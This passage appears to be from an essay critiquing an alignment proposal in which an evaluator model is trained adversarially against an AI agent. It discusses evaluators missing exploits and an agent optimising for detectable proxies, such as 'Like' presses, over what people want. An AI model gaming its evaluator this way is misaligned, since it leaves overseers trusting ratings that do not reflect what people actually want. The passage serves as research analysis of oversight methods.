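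Both players would train against each other's current and past versions, much as in AlphaStar's league. The evaluator alone would also train against simulated future versions of the agent, an idea borrowed from unrolled GANs, and on examples altered to maximize its errors. In "contrastive dreaming", the designers would adjust an input until the evaluator rated it as highly as possible, then train the evaluator on it as an example of something bad. But if the evaluator is already good, some of these inputs might deserve their ratings, and the technique would teach it to reject them.

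The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it is unclear whether anyone could tell that the evaluator was ahead of the agent. An evaluator may be better than the agent in most respects and still miss one trick, as KataGo missed the cyclic attack. The proposal acknowledges that a single ranking of ability may not exist.

A deeper objection is that the evaluator could stay ahead of the generator and still have the wrong standard. It can select only for qualities it can detect, so training might produce a very capable agent that specialises in those. For example, it is easy to measure whether someone presses a "Like" button, but much harder to determine what that person wants.

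The reply is that people would supply good examples at the start and the agent would keep supplying bad ones, which would push the evaluator towards what people want. The proposal's defence includes the caveat that this might not happen, since many different standards could fit the same initial examples. It cites GANs as some encouragement, because their images come close to the data, though they still contain visible errors. But a GAN's checker trains on samples of what the generator should produce, whereas a few examples of good behaviour would not cover the new situations in which a more capable agent might act.

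The objection is weaker for proofs. Mathematicians mostly want each step of a proof to follow from the last, and a verifier can check that by reading the proof.
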